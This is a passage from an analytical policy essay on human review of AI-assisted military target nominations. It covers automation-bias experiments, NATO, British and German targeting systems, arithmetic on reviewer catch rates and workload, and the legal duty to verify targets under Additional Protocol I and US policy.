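Combat-identification researchers have long studied a smaller version of this problem. Some infantry aids work like Patriot's identification friend or foe system, with an interrogator on a soldier's rifle and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet. Researchers have simulated these aids to study whether soldiers would rely on them more sensibly if they knew how often the aids were wrong.

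*The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) reviews earlier work in which people who knew an aid's reliability trusted and used it more appropriately than people who had to guess. The paper's own experiment shows why using an aid more appropriately isn't the same as catching its errors. Seventy participants from a Canadian university searched sonar images for naval mines. Half the images contained a mine, and software drew a rectangle wherever it detected one.

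The software was right on 83 percent of images throughout, but the researchers changed the kind of mistake it made:

| Setting | Mines marked, of 50 | False alarms, in 50 images without mines | Share of marks that were right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer false alarms | 39 | 6 | 87% |
| More false alarms | 45 | 12 | 79% |

Half of the participants learned which setting was in use and its false alarm rate. The researchers used signal detection theory to separate sensitivity, which is how well someone can tell a mine from a rock, from response bias, which is how ready someone is to say "mine" when in doubt. Sensitivity is calculated as *d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate), where *z* converts each rate to a position on a normal curve. An operator who reports every rock as a mine will find more mines without being better at recognizing them.

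Telling participants the false alarm rate increased their trust and steadied their response bias. Uninformed participants became more willing to report mines when the software did, while informed participants hardly changed. But knowing the rate made no difference to sensitivity, since participants still didn't know which 12 of the 50 empty images would produce a false alarm.

An infantry simulation produced a similar result with a different aid, a display of friendly soldiers' positions. The display was far less useful when it updated ten seconds late, whether or not the players knew about the delay. Players who knew could distrust the displayed positions, but they still couldn't tell where the soldiers were now.

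The software in the mine experiment didn't help much overall. After some practice, participants working alone were right 84 percent of the time. With the software they scored 81 or 82 percent, slightly worse than either they or the software did alone. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, another experiment on undersea threats, also found that automatic cues didn't improve detection when people were alert.

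Maven helped analysts much more in the 18th Airborne Corps' test, probably because it narrowed what they had to search. Software helps less when a person has already examined the same small picture.

### Why a better machine can be harder to check

Reviewers can catch a smaller share of a machine's mistakes as the machine improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when an aid was consistently highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

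An analyst reviewing nominations from software that is wrong one time in five will find mistakes every few minutes, learn what they look like, and have good reason to open the source pictures. If the software improves until it is wrong once in 500 nominations, the same analyst may check for days and find nothing. Careful checking feels like wasted effort, especially if a supervisor counts how many files the analyst finishes. That may be how the Army targeter came to click "accept, accept, accept", and the targeter would have accepted a bad nomination the same way.

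The remaining mistakes may also be harder to catch. A better classifier should stop confusing rocks with trucks before it stops confusing seed warehouses with ammunition stores, since the two kinds of warehouse can look alike from above. Reviewers then no longer see the easy errors that were good for practice, and they can't resolve the remaining ones from the picture alone.

More accurate software will still let fewer errors through in total if it improves faster than its reviewers deteriorate. But reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of the errors as the software improves, so a catch rate measured with last year's model is a poor guide for a commander using the next one.

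The experiments may understate the problem. The advice in the aircraft and drone tasks was wrong half the time, which gave people many chances to become suspicious. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* describes 295 people judging whether faces were real, with guidance that was also right only half the time. A high error rate lets researchers collect many mistakes in a short session, but it poorly reproduces the experience of working for months with a machine that is nearly always right.

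Automation bias also includes errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. If a platform draws no protective blue box around a school, a reviewer may assume there is nothing there to protect. Kahn and colleagues couldn't measure such errors because their participants always answered before any advice arrived and could revise their answers only if they received advice.

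### The cost of rejecting good advice

Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault. It means rejecting a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement despite evidence that the machine is more reliable. In targeting, it could leave a correctly identified missile launcher free to fire at allied troops. It can also harm civilians, because machines issue warnings as well as target nominations. Commanders at Minab bypassed software alerts that their intelligence was old, and a person who dismisses a correct label of "school" makes the same kind of mistake.

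*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* summarizes five experiments by Carragher and Hancock, in which people used simulated face-recognition software to help them decide whether two photographs showed the same person. People scored better with help from software that was more than 90.5 percent accurate. But the human–software teams consistently did worse than the software would have done alone, because people overturned some of its correct decisions and missed some of its errors.

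False alarms can produce aversion too. Knocton and colleagues describe the "cry-wolf" effect, in which people who have seen many false alarms begin to ignore true ones. The effect is stronger when a smaller share of the alarms is correct. In the Army's test, 44 percent of the marks made by Maven's software were correct, so a reviewer who got used to dismissing the wrong ones might well dismiss some real targets.

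Kahn and colleagues report aversion in about 45 percent of trials for the public and 44 percent for the cadets, and conclude that it was far more common than automation bias. These figures are probably much too high. They describe these as trials in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, and count 516 of them for the cadets. But 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, and the AI advised them in about 44 percent of rounds, so only about 519 rounds included any advice. Random advice would have contradicted only about half of the first answers in those rounds. The count therefore seems to include many rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct first answer, and keeping that answer isn't aversion.

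The paper acknowledges that even in a real disagreement, someone who keeps their answer may have been confident in it. The cadet experiment is much better evidence on automation bias than on aversion.

### What might help reviewers

Participants in the aircraft and drone experiments all made their own judgment before seeing the machine's answer. Neither experiment included a group that saw the machine's answer first, so they can't show how much this helped, but the drone results show that it isn't enough. Holbrook and colleagues suggest trying a compulsory pause for thought, or giving advice only on request. They cite work by Buçinca and colleagues on planning healthy meals, in which steps that made people think more analytically reduced their overreliance on AI.

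An automated nomination makes this awkward, because the machine labels the target before the reviewer sees it. A headquarters could still show an analyst the building without its label and ask what it is. That would keep the advantage of a machine search and produce a separate opinion. It would also create a record of disagreements, which is useful even if the analyst later accepts the machine's label.

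**Showing confidence.** Horowitz and Kahn found that describing an AI as extensively tested raised the rate at which people switched their answers by only about 2 percentage points, and the rate rose whether or not the AI was right. That description applied to the AI in general, and a confidence score for each detection might work better if the scores were accurate.

How a system presents its confidence may also matter. In another pair of experiments, Hood asked online volunteers to decide which films to produce, with advice in words ("likely") or numbers ("75-percent probability"). Volunteers he had led to see themselves as non-experts accepted more of the advice if its format changed between practice and the main task. This is a reason for allies who share a system to agree on how it displays uncertainty, although it isn't evidence of more mistakes, because the film choices had no right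 answers.

Labeling a person "unknown" instead of guessing doesn't guarantee that reviewers will be cautious either. Scimex's *Unidentified bystanders in warzones are seen as guilty until proven innocent* (2024) reports five experiments in which more than 2,000 people decided whether to bomb a dangerous enemy when the bomb would also kill a bystander. When they knew the bystander was an innocent civilian, 24 percent supported the bombing, compared with 53 percent when nobody knew who the bystander was. Reviewers may need an explicit rule for what to do when a person is unidentified.

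A supervisor could slip false nominations into the queue to measure how often reviewers catch them, which a force doesn't now know. Researchers already measure performance this way. Carragher and Hancock, for example, gave their simulated software mistakes that the real algorithm hadn't made. Planted errors might also keep reviewers in practice after real errors become rare, though none of the experiments here tested whether people become more watchful when they expect them. The supervisor would need a foolproof way to remove the false targets before anyone could strike them.

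**Requiring a second source.** Requiring a second source has the best support from real strikes but very little from the laboratory. Participants in these experiments couldn't telephone someone, order another picture or open a different database. The closest research concerns people who receive conflicting advice from a human and a machine. Pearson (2016) describes an experiment by Lyons and Stokes in which people relied more heavily on automation when the risk was higher. The experiment had only 40 participants, and the human source may have been inconsistent. If the result holds, it is worrying, because a second source ought to count most in the riskiest decisions.

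A second source should still be a better bet than a warning about bias, because it may supply a fact that contradicts the machine.

### From a short task to a targeting staff

The percentages in these experiments don't transfer to a military headquarters. Most participants were civilians who had learned the task minutes earlier, and they had seconds to decide, no colleagues to ask and nobody's life at stake. Professional analysts know more about what they are looking at and can take hours or days in deliberate targeting, so they should catch many errors that a novice would miss.

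Real work is also harder because analysts have long shifts, and the undersea experiment found that tired people became more confident in their false alarms. This is a particular problem for any procedure that sends only doubtful cases to a second reviewer, because a tired analyst may not doubt the cases that need one.

Errors also differ in whether they repeat. A random wrong answer about one aircraft doesn't make the next answer wrong. *The influence of agent reliability on trust in human-agent collaboration* (Fan, Oh and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment with 60 command-and-control teams, designed around the fact that many real failures are systematic. A classifier that mistakes one silage clamp for a military earth bank will probably do it again at the next farm, which gives an alert reviewer a pattern to spot.

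Several stages of review could make up for weak individual checks if later reviewers re-examine the evidence instead of relying on earlier approvals as they may have done at Minab. None of the experiments described here with published results measured this, because they all tested people deciding alone. Kahn and colleagues also warn that standing orders could require staff to trust an algorithm more than it deserves, in which case even an unbiased officer would pass on its errors. They propose testing this with teams in the laboratory.

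A military exercise would be a more realistic setting for such an experiment. The organizers of the 18th Airborne Corps' Scarlet Dragon exercises know what each practice target is. They could falsely label some harmless objects as military, follow each object's file from the first analyst to the approving officer without letting anyone fire on the object, and record who stopped the file and what information they had used.

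## Automated reconnaissance in Europe and the arithmetic of review

Nobody outside the armed forces knows the catch rate of a working headquarters, but simple arithmetic can show the effect of different rates. That effect depends heavily on the number of nominations, and NATO, Britain and Germany are all buying software that should increase that number.

One European general wants to identify 3,000 targets a day, according to *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, a 2026 study by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence research centre in London. *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, from the Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC), which advises NATO, warns that the alliance lacks the capacity to attack even hundreds of targets a day. It proposes a redesign around AI that could raise capacity more than tenfold without more human targeteers.

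Human review should make each strike in such a system less likely to hit the wrong thing. But if a force strikes ten times as many targets and its reviewers and software get no better, it will make ten times as many mistakes. Adding reviewers helps much less if they all rely on the same data.

### NATO's version of Maven

NATO's communications agency, NCIA, finalized the purchase of the Maven Smart System on 25 March 2025, according to its *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). The agency bought it for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. Rozouvan's *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* reports that NATO took only six months over the purchase and considered no competing bids. Nine member countries were already using Maven. NATO didn't disclose the price, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI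 for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025).

Like the American version, NATO's includes language models. The purchase didn't in itself change who checks, validates and approves a target.

NATO's doctrine leaves open whether a person has to recognise the object, so the answer depends largely on how each headquarters sets up the software. An analyst might have to open the picture before a detection moves on, or the detection might reach the next desk with only the machine's label. Public descriptions of the NATO version don't appear to specify which happens.

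Janes reports that the software is running at SHAPE and at another NATO headquarters, in Brunssum in the Netherlands. It quotes Vice Admiral Morley as saying, "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us." In August 2025 the Joint Warfare Centre (2025), which directs NATO exercises from Norway, was training its staff to build Maven into those exercises.

### Britain's Asgard

Asgard is the British Army's network for finding and attacking targets. Rozouvan reports in *British Army's Asgard C2 and targeting network revealed* that it works with "any sensor", including drones, radar and soldiers' own eyes. The software identifies targets, ranks them and suggests weapons. According to the Army's description, a person decides only after these steps. That person therefore receives a nomination with a priority and a suggested weapon, which could make it look more thoroughly checked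 than it is.

POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, gives an example of how the wider system might work. After a report of an enemy tank, the system alerts a commander that a reconnaissance drone is close enough to confirm it. The drone confirms the tank's position, and the system matches the tank to the best weapon nearby. The second look is valuable, particularly if it comes from a different kind of sensor. But if a building has been wrongly labelled, confirming its position would do little to correct the error.

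British officials have said Asgard has a "human in the loop", meaning that someone has to approve an attack. They also suggested this could change, according to Drone Wars UK's *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI*, which cites a newspaper report that the system can technically run without human oversight. Drone Wars UK campaigns against armed drones, but the company Helsing also leaves room for a looser arrangement. In Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing involved in British Army’s ASGARD project to improve targeting*, the company promises that an operator stays "in or on the loop" for critical decisions about its HX-2 attack drone. A person "on the loop" supervises and can intervene, but the system doesn't have to wait for approval, as in Patriot's automatic mode.

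The Army first tried Asgard in Estonia in May 2025. In June 2026 the head of the Army, General Sir Roly Walker, said the system would let a corps, a formation of tens of thousands of soldiers, hit ten times as many targets a day. He also said a planning cycle that once took 72 hours could now take one hour, according to InternetUA's *Танк проти коня* (2026), a Ukrainian report of his speech. In a recent exercise, staff in a London Underground station had used the system to control units in Estonia.

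By November, ground robots were also supplying targets. West (2026) reports in *ARX robot first to plug into British Army’s ASGARD network* that two tracked vehicles from ARX Robotics identified targets during an exercise in Kenya and sent them to Asgard. ARX says this made finding, deciding on and attacking a target ten times faster. The brigade that tried the robots is due to go to NATO's eastern flank in April 2027.

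Asgard is part of the Digital Targeting Web, a larger project meant to connect all of Britain's armed forces. The government plans to spend £1.8 billion on it, according to Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026). The government promised a first usable version in 2026 and delivery in 2027. In November 2026, RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* judged that the project had strong foundations but that gaps remained in carrying it out.

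### Germany's Uranos KI

Uranos KI (KI is the German abbreviation for AI) is a reconnaissance network for Germany's 45th Armoured Brigade in Lithuania. Its algorithms will turn data from drones, radars, cameras, satellites and lasers into a current picture of the area. The German newspaper *Handelsblatt* put the cost at about €170 million, according to *German army preparing to introduce dozens of AI systems from 2027*.

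Parliament's budget committee approved the money in December 2025, as wwi mail-service (2025) reported. Two teams are competing, Airbus with the drone maker Quantum Systems and Helsing with ARX Robotics. Each team will deliver four complete systems for several years of parallel testing before the army chooses a winner, according to osna.fm's *Germany Contracts Airbus, Helsing for AI-Powered Surveillance System*.

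heise online's *Surveillance AI for the Bundeswehr* reported that the winning system might reach the brigade as early as 2026, but the army was still testing both systems that autumn. Euronews' *Germany tests Kamikaze drones and AI targeting technology in Lithuania* (2026) describes trials in Lithuania in November, though it isn't clear whether they included Uranos KI.

Public descriptions of Uranos KI cover the data and the picture that the software produces, but don't specify what a person has to confirm. A soldier might review each detection before it appears on the map, or only when someone proposes to fire at it. Reviewing every detection first would protect everyone who uses the map, including allies who can't open the original images. It would also take much more work, since many detections will never become targets.

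Britain and Germany share some suppliers. Helsing and ARX both contribute to Asgard and form one of the two German teams. If Germany chooses that team, a British and a German system might one day use the same recognition model. An officer should then give less weight to agreement between the two systems, because a model that mistakes a silage clamp for a military earth bank would presumably make the same mistake for both armies.

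### How many wrong strikes get through

Suppose that a force receives *N* nominations in a day, a share *w* of them is wrong, and reviewers catch a share *c* of the wrong ones. If the force strikes everything that passes review,

wrong strikes = *N* × *w* × (1 − *c*)

The rates in the following examples are illustrative. If 10 percent of nominations are wrong and reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors, 100 nominations contain ten errors, and reviewers miss two. At the same rates, they miss 20 in 1,000 nominations.

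| Nominations a day | Wrong strikes without review | Wrong strikes if reviewers catch 80% | Catch rate needed to keep wrong strikes at 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10 | 2 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 98% |
| 3,000 | 300 | 60 | 99.3% |

Reviewers who catch 98 percent of errors instead of 80 percent miss one in 50 instead of one in five. Better software could achieve the same result. If only 1 percent of the 1,000 nominations were wrong, reviewers who caught 80 percent of the errors would again let two through. But they would probably have to find those errors in the software's hardest cases, and experiments suggest that people catch a smaller share of a machine's errors as it becomes more accurate.

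Review still greatly reduces the share of wrong strikes at any volume. If reviewers don't reject any correct nominations, 100 nominations lead to 90 correct strikes and two wrong ones, so review cuts the wrong share from 10 percent to about 2.2 percent. The share is the same for 1,000 nominations, which lead to 900 correct strikes and 20 wrong ones.

A commander who tracks only the percentage would therefore see no decline as the force went from 100 nominations a day to 1,000, even though it would be making 18 more wrong strikes every day. A force that reports its accuracy should also report the number of mistakes.

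### Errors that no reviewer can see

The formula treats every error as one that a good reviewer might notice. But shared-source errors are invisible to everyone who relies on the same records. If *s* is the share of errors that are invisible in this way, and *k* reviewers check each nomination independently, then

wrong strikes = *N* × *w* × [*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *c*)ᵏ]

Here *c* is the share of visible errors that each reviewer catches. Suppose again that there are 1,000 nominations and 100 errors, but that 20 of the errors come from a faulty database and are invisible to reviewers. The first reviewer catches 64 of the 80 visible errors, leaving 16 visible and 20 invisible errors.

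| Reviewers | Wrong strikes if every error is visible | Wrong strikes if 20% of errors are invisible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 36 |
| 2 | 4 | 23.2 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 20.6 |

A third reviewer would bring the total below one if there were no database errors, but with those errors even a hundred reviewers couldn't get it below 20. The 98 percent catch rate in the previous example is also impossible, because nobody can catch more than 80 percent of the errors using this evidence.

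Review also changes the mix of errors that remain. Database errors make up a fifth of the total before review, more than half after one reviewer, and about 97 percent after three. A headquarters with several careful reviewers could therefore have a very good record of catching the mistakes it knows how to look for while being almost unaware of those that remain.

Suppose that after the first ordinary review, someone checks each surviving nomination against a separate source, such as a fresh photograph, a public map or a person who knows the town. Even if this check caught only half of the remaining errors, whether or not they were visible in the old evidence, it would reduce the 36 wrong strikes to 18. No number of additional reviewers could get the total that low using only that evidence.

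This is a good reason to pay for a second source before hiring a third reviewer, although a new satellite image helps little if the analyst uses the same database to identify the building.

An ally can supply the separate source, but only if its objection stops the strike. Suppose two allies receive the same 1,000 nominations, all 100 errors among them are visible, and each ally independently catches 80 percent of the errors. If both have to approve a strike, four errors get through. If either can strike alone, an error is stopped only when both catch it, which happens 64 percent of the time, so 36 get through. (The match with the figure in the table is a coincidence.) One ally alone would let 20 through, so two allies with separate systems could make more mistakes than one.

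In their RUSI study of European targeting, Tollast, Sylvia and Savill (2026) warn that one ally might recognize that striking a target would endanger civilians while another's unconnected system wrongly identifies it as legitimate. Allies might also waste scarce weapons by striking the same target twice. Sharing rejected nominations, with the reasons, would reduce both problems.

### How long a reviewer has

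Twenty reviewers each working eight hours have 9,600 minutes between them. That is 9.6 minutes per nomination at 1,000 nominations a day, and 3.2 minutes at 3,000. These times allow for no breaks, meetings or second opinions. If two people have to look at every nomination, each has half as long.

A staff of 20 is small but consistent with what Maven's supporters advertise. AIN's *NATO acquires the Palantir military AI system* (2025) cites a *Financial Times* report that the software lets 20 to 50 soldiers do analysis that once took hundreds or thousands. Even with 50 reviewers, each of 3,000 nominations would get eight minutes of review. Giving each one an hour would take 375 reviewers.

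In 3.2 minutes, an analyst can compare a label with a picture and perhaps check the no-strike list, which may be enough for a tank in a field. There isn't enough time to order a new photograph or get an answer from another agency. The time limit therefore affects which checks analysts can make as well as how carefully they make them, and it tends to rule out the separate sources they could use to find a database error.

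If the catch rate fell from 80 to 60 percent as nominations rose from 1,000 to 3,000, the number of wrong strikes would rise from 20 to 120. The higher volume alone would add 40 of the extra 100, and the lower catch rate would add the other 60. Nobody has measured how fast the catch rate falls in a real headquarters when reviewers have less time for each nomination, but it very likely does fall.

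The war with Iran put staff under similar pressure. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* quotes Bloomberg's finding that staff had to reassess and approve more than a thousand potential targets. The work took days, where in earlier conflicts it had taken weeks or months.

Some people in British defence want checks to take less time. Tollast and colleagues quote a principle from the Digital Targeting Web's core team that assurance, legality, ethics and security "must accelerate tempo, not constrain it." They reply that safeguards are extra steps and can't speed up a process any more than friction can speed up a moving object.

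They're right about a single nomination, but over a whole campaign a force can do some of the checking in advance. Staff who map a district's schools and clinics before the fighting starts save time for every later reviewer. Rejecting a false target also leaves a weapon for a real one. The core team's principle is reasonable if it means preparing earlier, but dangerous if it means dropping any check that slows a strike.

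### What a false detection costs

Without human review, a false detection can lead directly to an attack. Tollast and colleagues describe how this could happen within seconds. A satellite detects a possible target, and a drone investigates and sends coordinates straight to an artillery unit, with no human involvement. The drone might catch some of the satellite's errors, so the catch rate needn't be zero. But if the drone's software makes a mistake, nobody is there to notice, and the software may repeat it at every similar site.

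With review, most false detections only take up reviewers' time. In the example with 1,000 nominations, reviewers spend about 13 hours of their combined working day on the 80 errors they catch, which is little time for preventing 80 wrong strikes.

An enemy can try to add to the reviewers' work with decoys. Tollast and colleagues warn that false radio and radar signals could waste reconnaissance aircraft and drones as well as ammunition. If decoys added 1,000 false nominations a day to the original 1,000, the 20 reviewers would have 4.8 minutes for each instead of 9.6. Even if they caught every decoy, they would have less time to check other nominations, such as the seed warehouse, and this could lead to wrong strikes.

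Review also adds delay, during which the target can move. Satellite pictures of moving targets may arrive too late even before review, which is one reason Ukraine relies heavily on intercepted signals to locate them.

Suppose that half of all mobile targets leave within an hour, and half of the remainder within the next. If nominations arrive evenly through the day and each review takes 9.6 minutes, about 90 percent of the targets will still be in place when their reviews end. If all 1,000 nominations arrive at the start of the day, the last reviews finish eight hours later, and only about 18 percent of the 1,000 targets will still be in place when their reviews end. The reviewers do the same amount of work in both cases, so most of the loss in the second case comes from waiting in the queue.

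The lost targets matter because a missile launcher that escapes may fire at allied troops or at a town. Reviewers will also reject some correct nominations by mistake. If they rejected 10 percent of the correct ones in the example of 100 nominations, the force would make 81 correct strikes instead of 90, and about 2.4 percent of all its strikes would be wrong.

Delay can also cause wrong strikes that the formula doesn't count. If civilians arrive after the review, the nomination was still correct when the analyst approved it, so nobody would record a reviewing error.

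### Spending more time on the risky nominations

Spending equal time on every nomination is a poor use of reviewers. A tank in open country is easier to identify than a warehouse in a town, and a mistake about it is less likely to kill civilians. The tank may also move soon, so it needs a faster decision than the warehouse does.

Suppose 800 of the 1,000 nominations are vehicles in open country, and 5 percent of those nominations are wrong. The other 200 are buildings or vehicles near houses, and 30 percent of those are wrong. That makes 40 errors in the first group and 60 in the second. If reviewers spend 9.6 minutes on each nomination and catch 80 percent of the errors in both groups, eight wrong strikes remain in open country and 12 near houses.

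They could instead spend three minutes on each vehicle in open country, which would leave 36 minutes for each vehicle near houses. If the catch rate fell to 70 percent in the first group and rose to 90 percent in the second, there would be 12 wrong strikes in open country and six near houses. The total would fall only from 20 to 18, but the number near houses would halve. A simple count of errors would therefore leave out most of the benefit of sorting.

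Sorting can also become an excuse for not reviewing the easier group at all. According to Tollast and colleagues, the British organisation responsible for the Digital Targeting Web has listed "automation by default, human by exception" as one of its principles. It's unclear whether this applies to approving strikes or mainly to handling data. If it meant that nobody reviewed the 800 vehicles in the example, all 40 errors among them would get through. Reviewers could then spend 48 minutes on each of the other 200, but even if they caught every error in that group, the 40 missed errors would be more than twice the 18 missed with full coverage.

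A bigger difficulty is that someone has to sort the nominations before anyone has reviewed them. If the software sorts by its own label, a school labelled as part of a naval base may go into the routine pile. The official record on the school at Minab would have had this effect, since the 2019 correction was in a tool with no link to the target database. Sorting by the software's confidence is no better, because a classifier can give a wrong label high confidence when a building looks exactly like an ammunition store.

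The sort should therefore use facts that don't depend on the label. A headquarters could measure the distance to the nearest house, check the age of the database entry, and count the separate sensors that have detected the object. It could also send anything that a public map marks as a school or clinic to the slow pile, whatever the military record shows.

Reviewers should also thoroughly examine a random sample of the routine pile. If they checked 40 nominations a day from the 800 vehicles, they would expect to find about two errors a day, or about 14 a week. If they found many more, the headquarters would know the sort had stopped working, perhaps because the weather had changed or the enemy had introduced a new decoy.

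Risk can also determine who makes the decision. Tollast and colleagues expect ministers and senior officers to keep control of the most sensitive targets, but argue that these officials can't supervise hundreds of strikes a day. Mid-level or junior commanders would have to approve most strikes, especially those against targets of opportunity. This would leave fewer strikes waiting for senior approval, but it wouldn't improve the evidence, and a junior commander near the front may have less access to other sources than a headquarters does.

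### Objections to the arithmetic

More nominations lead to more wrong strikes only if the force also carries out more strikes. Suppose a force has 100 weapons to use each day. With the same error and catch rates, about two strikes will be wrong whether the software nominates 110 targets or 3,000. More nominations could help, because the commander could choose the 100 with the best evidence.

This is probably the strongest argument against worrying about the general's 3,000, which was a goal for identifying targets, not striking them. The argument depends on weapons staying scarce and on commanders choosing the targets they are surest of over the ones they most want to destroy. Walker said only the supply of munitions really limited how many targets Asgard could help a corps hit. Cheap attack drones could raise that limit considerably.

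The share of wrong nominations is also unlikely to stay fixed. A force can get more nominations from the same software by accepting detections with lower confidence scores. If 10 percent of the first 1,000 nominations are wrong and 20 percent of the next 2,000 are, the 3,000 will include 500 errors. Reviewers who catch 80 percent of errors would let 100 through, compared with 60 if the error rate had stayed at 10 percent. Better sensors could lower the error rate.

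A count of wrong strikes gives equal weight to a missile wasted on a decoy in a field and one that kills children in a school. A force could make fewer wrong strikes and still kill more civilians if its remaining mistakes were in towns. Weighting each error by the number of people it might harm would be better, although the collateral damage estimate that would supply this number may rely on the same misidentification.

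Supporters of automation could fairly object that the example compares the software with a process that makes no errors. People also nominate wrong targets, as they did at Deir ez-Zor, and a system that combines more data might make fewer mistakes per target. Tollast and colleagues accept that this is possible in theory but consider it elusive and dependent on strong safeguards. A force could test whether the software makes fewer mistakes only if it knew the error rate of its human nominations, including those made before it bought the software.

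Error and catch rates for the formulas have not been published for any of the three European systems. A force could estimate both by investigating a random sample of nominations, including rejected ones, and planting some false ones in exercises. Walker says that Asgard changes every eight to 12 weeks, so the British Army would need to repeat the measurements at least four times a year to keep the estimates current.

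## What law and policy require of the human check

International law requires the people who plan and decide on an attack to verify the target as far as their time and equipment allow. It doesn't set a minimum share of targeting errors that they must catch. If two forces make the same mistake, one might have broken the law while the other, which had less time or poorer equipment, has not.

### The duty to verify

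The main rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and not a civilian person or object. It also requires constant care to spare civilians during an operation, and that duty continues after a commander has approved the strike.

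Britain, Germany and the Netherlands are parties to the protocol, but the United States, Turkey and Israel are not. The duty to verify still binds those three because it is also customary law, which applies to states that haven't joined the treaty. Both Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* and Human Rights Watch apply it to the United States on that basis.

When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible, given all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and no direct link to its headquarters, so very little checking was feasible. Staff planning to bomb a suspected ammunition store next week can order new photographs and ask other agencies what they know.

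Article 57 makes people responsible for verifying targets and lets them choose the method, which can include software. It doesn't specify that a person must look at the picture, but an analyst who clicks "accept" without examining anything hasn't verified the target. If software can easily compare a target list with public maps, the comparison is feasible, and a force that has the tool may be obliged to use it.

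Marta Bo, a researcher at a Dutch institute for international law, makes a similar argument in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026). Targeting platforms let planners choose which datasets to use, and can flag old data and bring in newer images. Bo argues that if staff fed such a platform outdated data and failed to set up these functions properly, that would itself breach the duty to take precautions. Her argument is convincing for tools a headquarters already has, but it's less clear that a state must buy tools it lacks.

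### When the doubt remains

Sometimes staff make every feasible check and still don't know what a building is used for. When there is doubt about an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house or school, Article 52 of the protocol requires the attacker to presume that it isn't contributing to military action. NATO's 2021 targeting doctrine includes this presumption, but the United States entered a reservation against it.

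The Pentagon's Law of War Manual, first issued in 2015, originally said that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status. In July 2023 the Pentagon revised it to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) calls this a reversal of a longstanding position. The Pentagon also added a section on feasible precautions to verify targets, according to Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*. The 2023 revision appears to be the latest, so the reservation in NATO's text no longer reliably reflects American policy.

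The remaining disagreement is over how much information is needed to overcome the presumption. Lawfare identifies this question as the key to understanding what the revision changed. Neither the protocol nor the manual gives a percentage. When the Department of War announced the revision, it emphasized that commanders could still act "at the speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments of the information they had.

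Suppose software gives the seed merchant's warehouse a 70 percent chance of being an ammunition store, and 70 percent of buildings with that score are ammunition stores. British and American officers have the same duty to make any further checks that are feasible. After that, their rules could diverge. The British officer would have to presume that a normally civilian building was still civilian, while the American might decide that 70 percent was enough to indicate a military objective.

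Even the British officer would have some discretion. Britain has declared that the protocol's parallel presumption, that a person is a civilian, applies only if substantial doubt remains after commanders have assessed the information. But if Britain refused to strike, the United States could still carry out the strike itself.

The presumption may also not protect the seed merchant, because it covers buildings that are normally civilian and an unidentified warehouse isn't obviously one of them. It works only if the decision-maker knows there is doubt. If a headquarters passes on the label "ammunition store" without the 70 percent, the approving officer has no reason to apply the presumption. At Minab, the official record described a military site, so the presumption would not have helped unless someone had first questioned the record.

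### Does American weapons policy cover reconnaissance software?

Directive 3000.09, the main American policy on autonomy in weapons, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said that under the directive a human operator had always been "in the loop" when forces used autonomous capabilities.

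The Pentagon last updated the directive in January 2023, according to a March report by the Congressional Research Service (2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered another update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* noted in July that the update was still pending. The deadline fell in early September, and it isn't clear whether the Pentagon met it.

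The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon may find and track targets by itself, but an operator chooses which ones to attack. The directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that aren't weapon systems.

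The directive therefore generally doesn't cover an unarmed drone whose software labels buildings and sends the coordinates to a headquarters, even if a missile hits one of those buildings ten minutes later. It would cover the same recognition software if it were in the missile's guidance system. This is an odd distinction if the aim is to prevent misidentification, since a wrong label can lead to the same deaths in either case.

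CSIS wants the Pentagon to extend its definition of an autonomous weapon to the software that selects targets and directs weapons. But the wording CSIS proposes still requires that the software be able to select and engage targets without further human intervention, so a version of Maven that needs a person to approve each strike could fall outside the definition.

Members of the House have proposed a wider rule in Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. It would require the Pentagon to regulate AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force, including software for developing targets. Bryan Clark, a defence analyst at the Hudson Institute, calls this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

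British and NATO policies on responsible AI already apply to Asgard and NATO's version of Maven, even when the software only proposes a target. NATO adopted six principles in 2021 and reaffirmed them in its 2024 strategy: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and mitigation of bias. Britain adopted its own principles in 2022 and issued rules for AI across defence in 2024.

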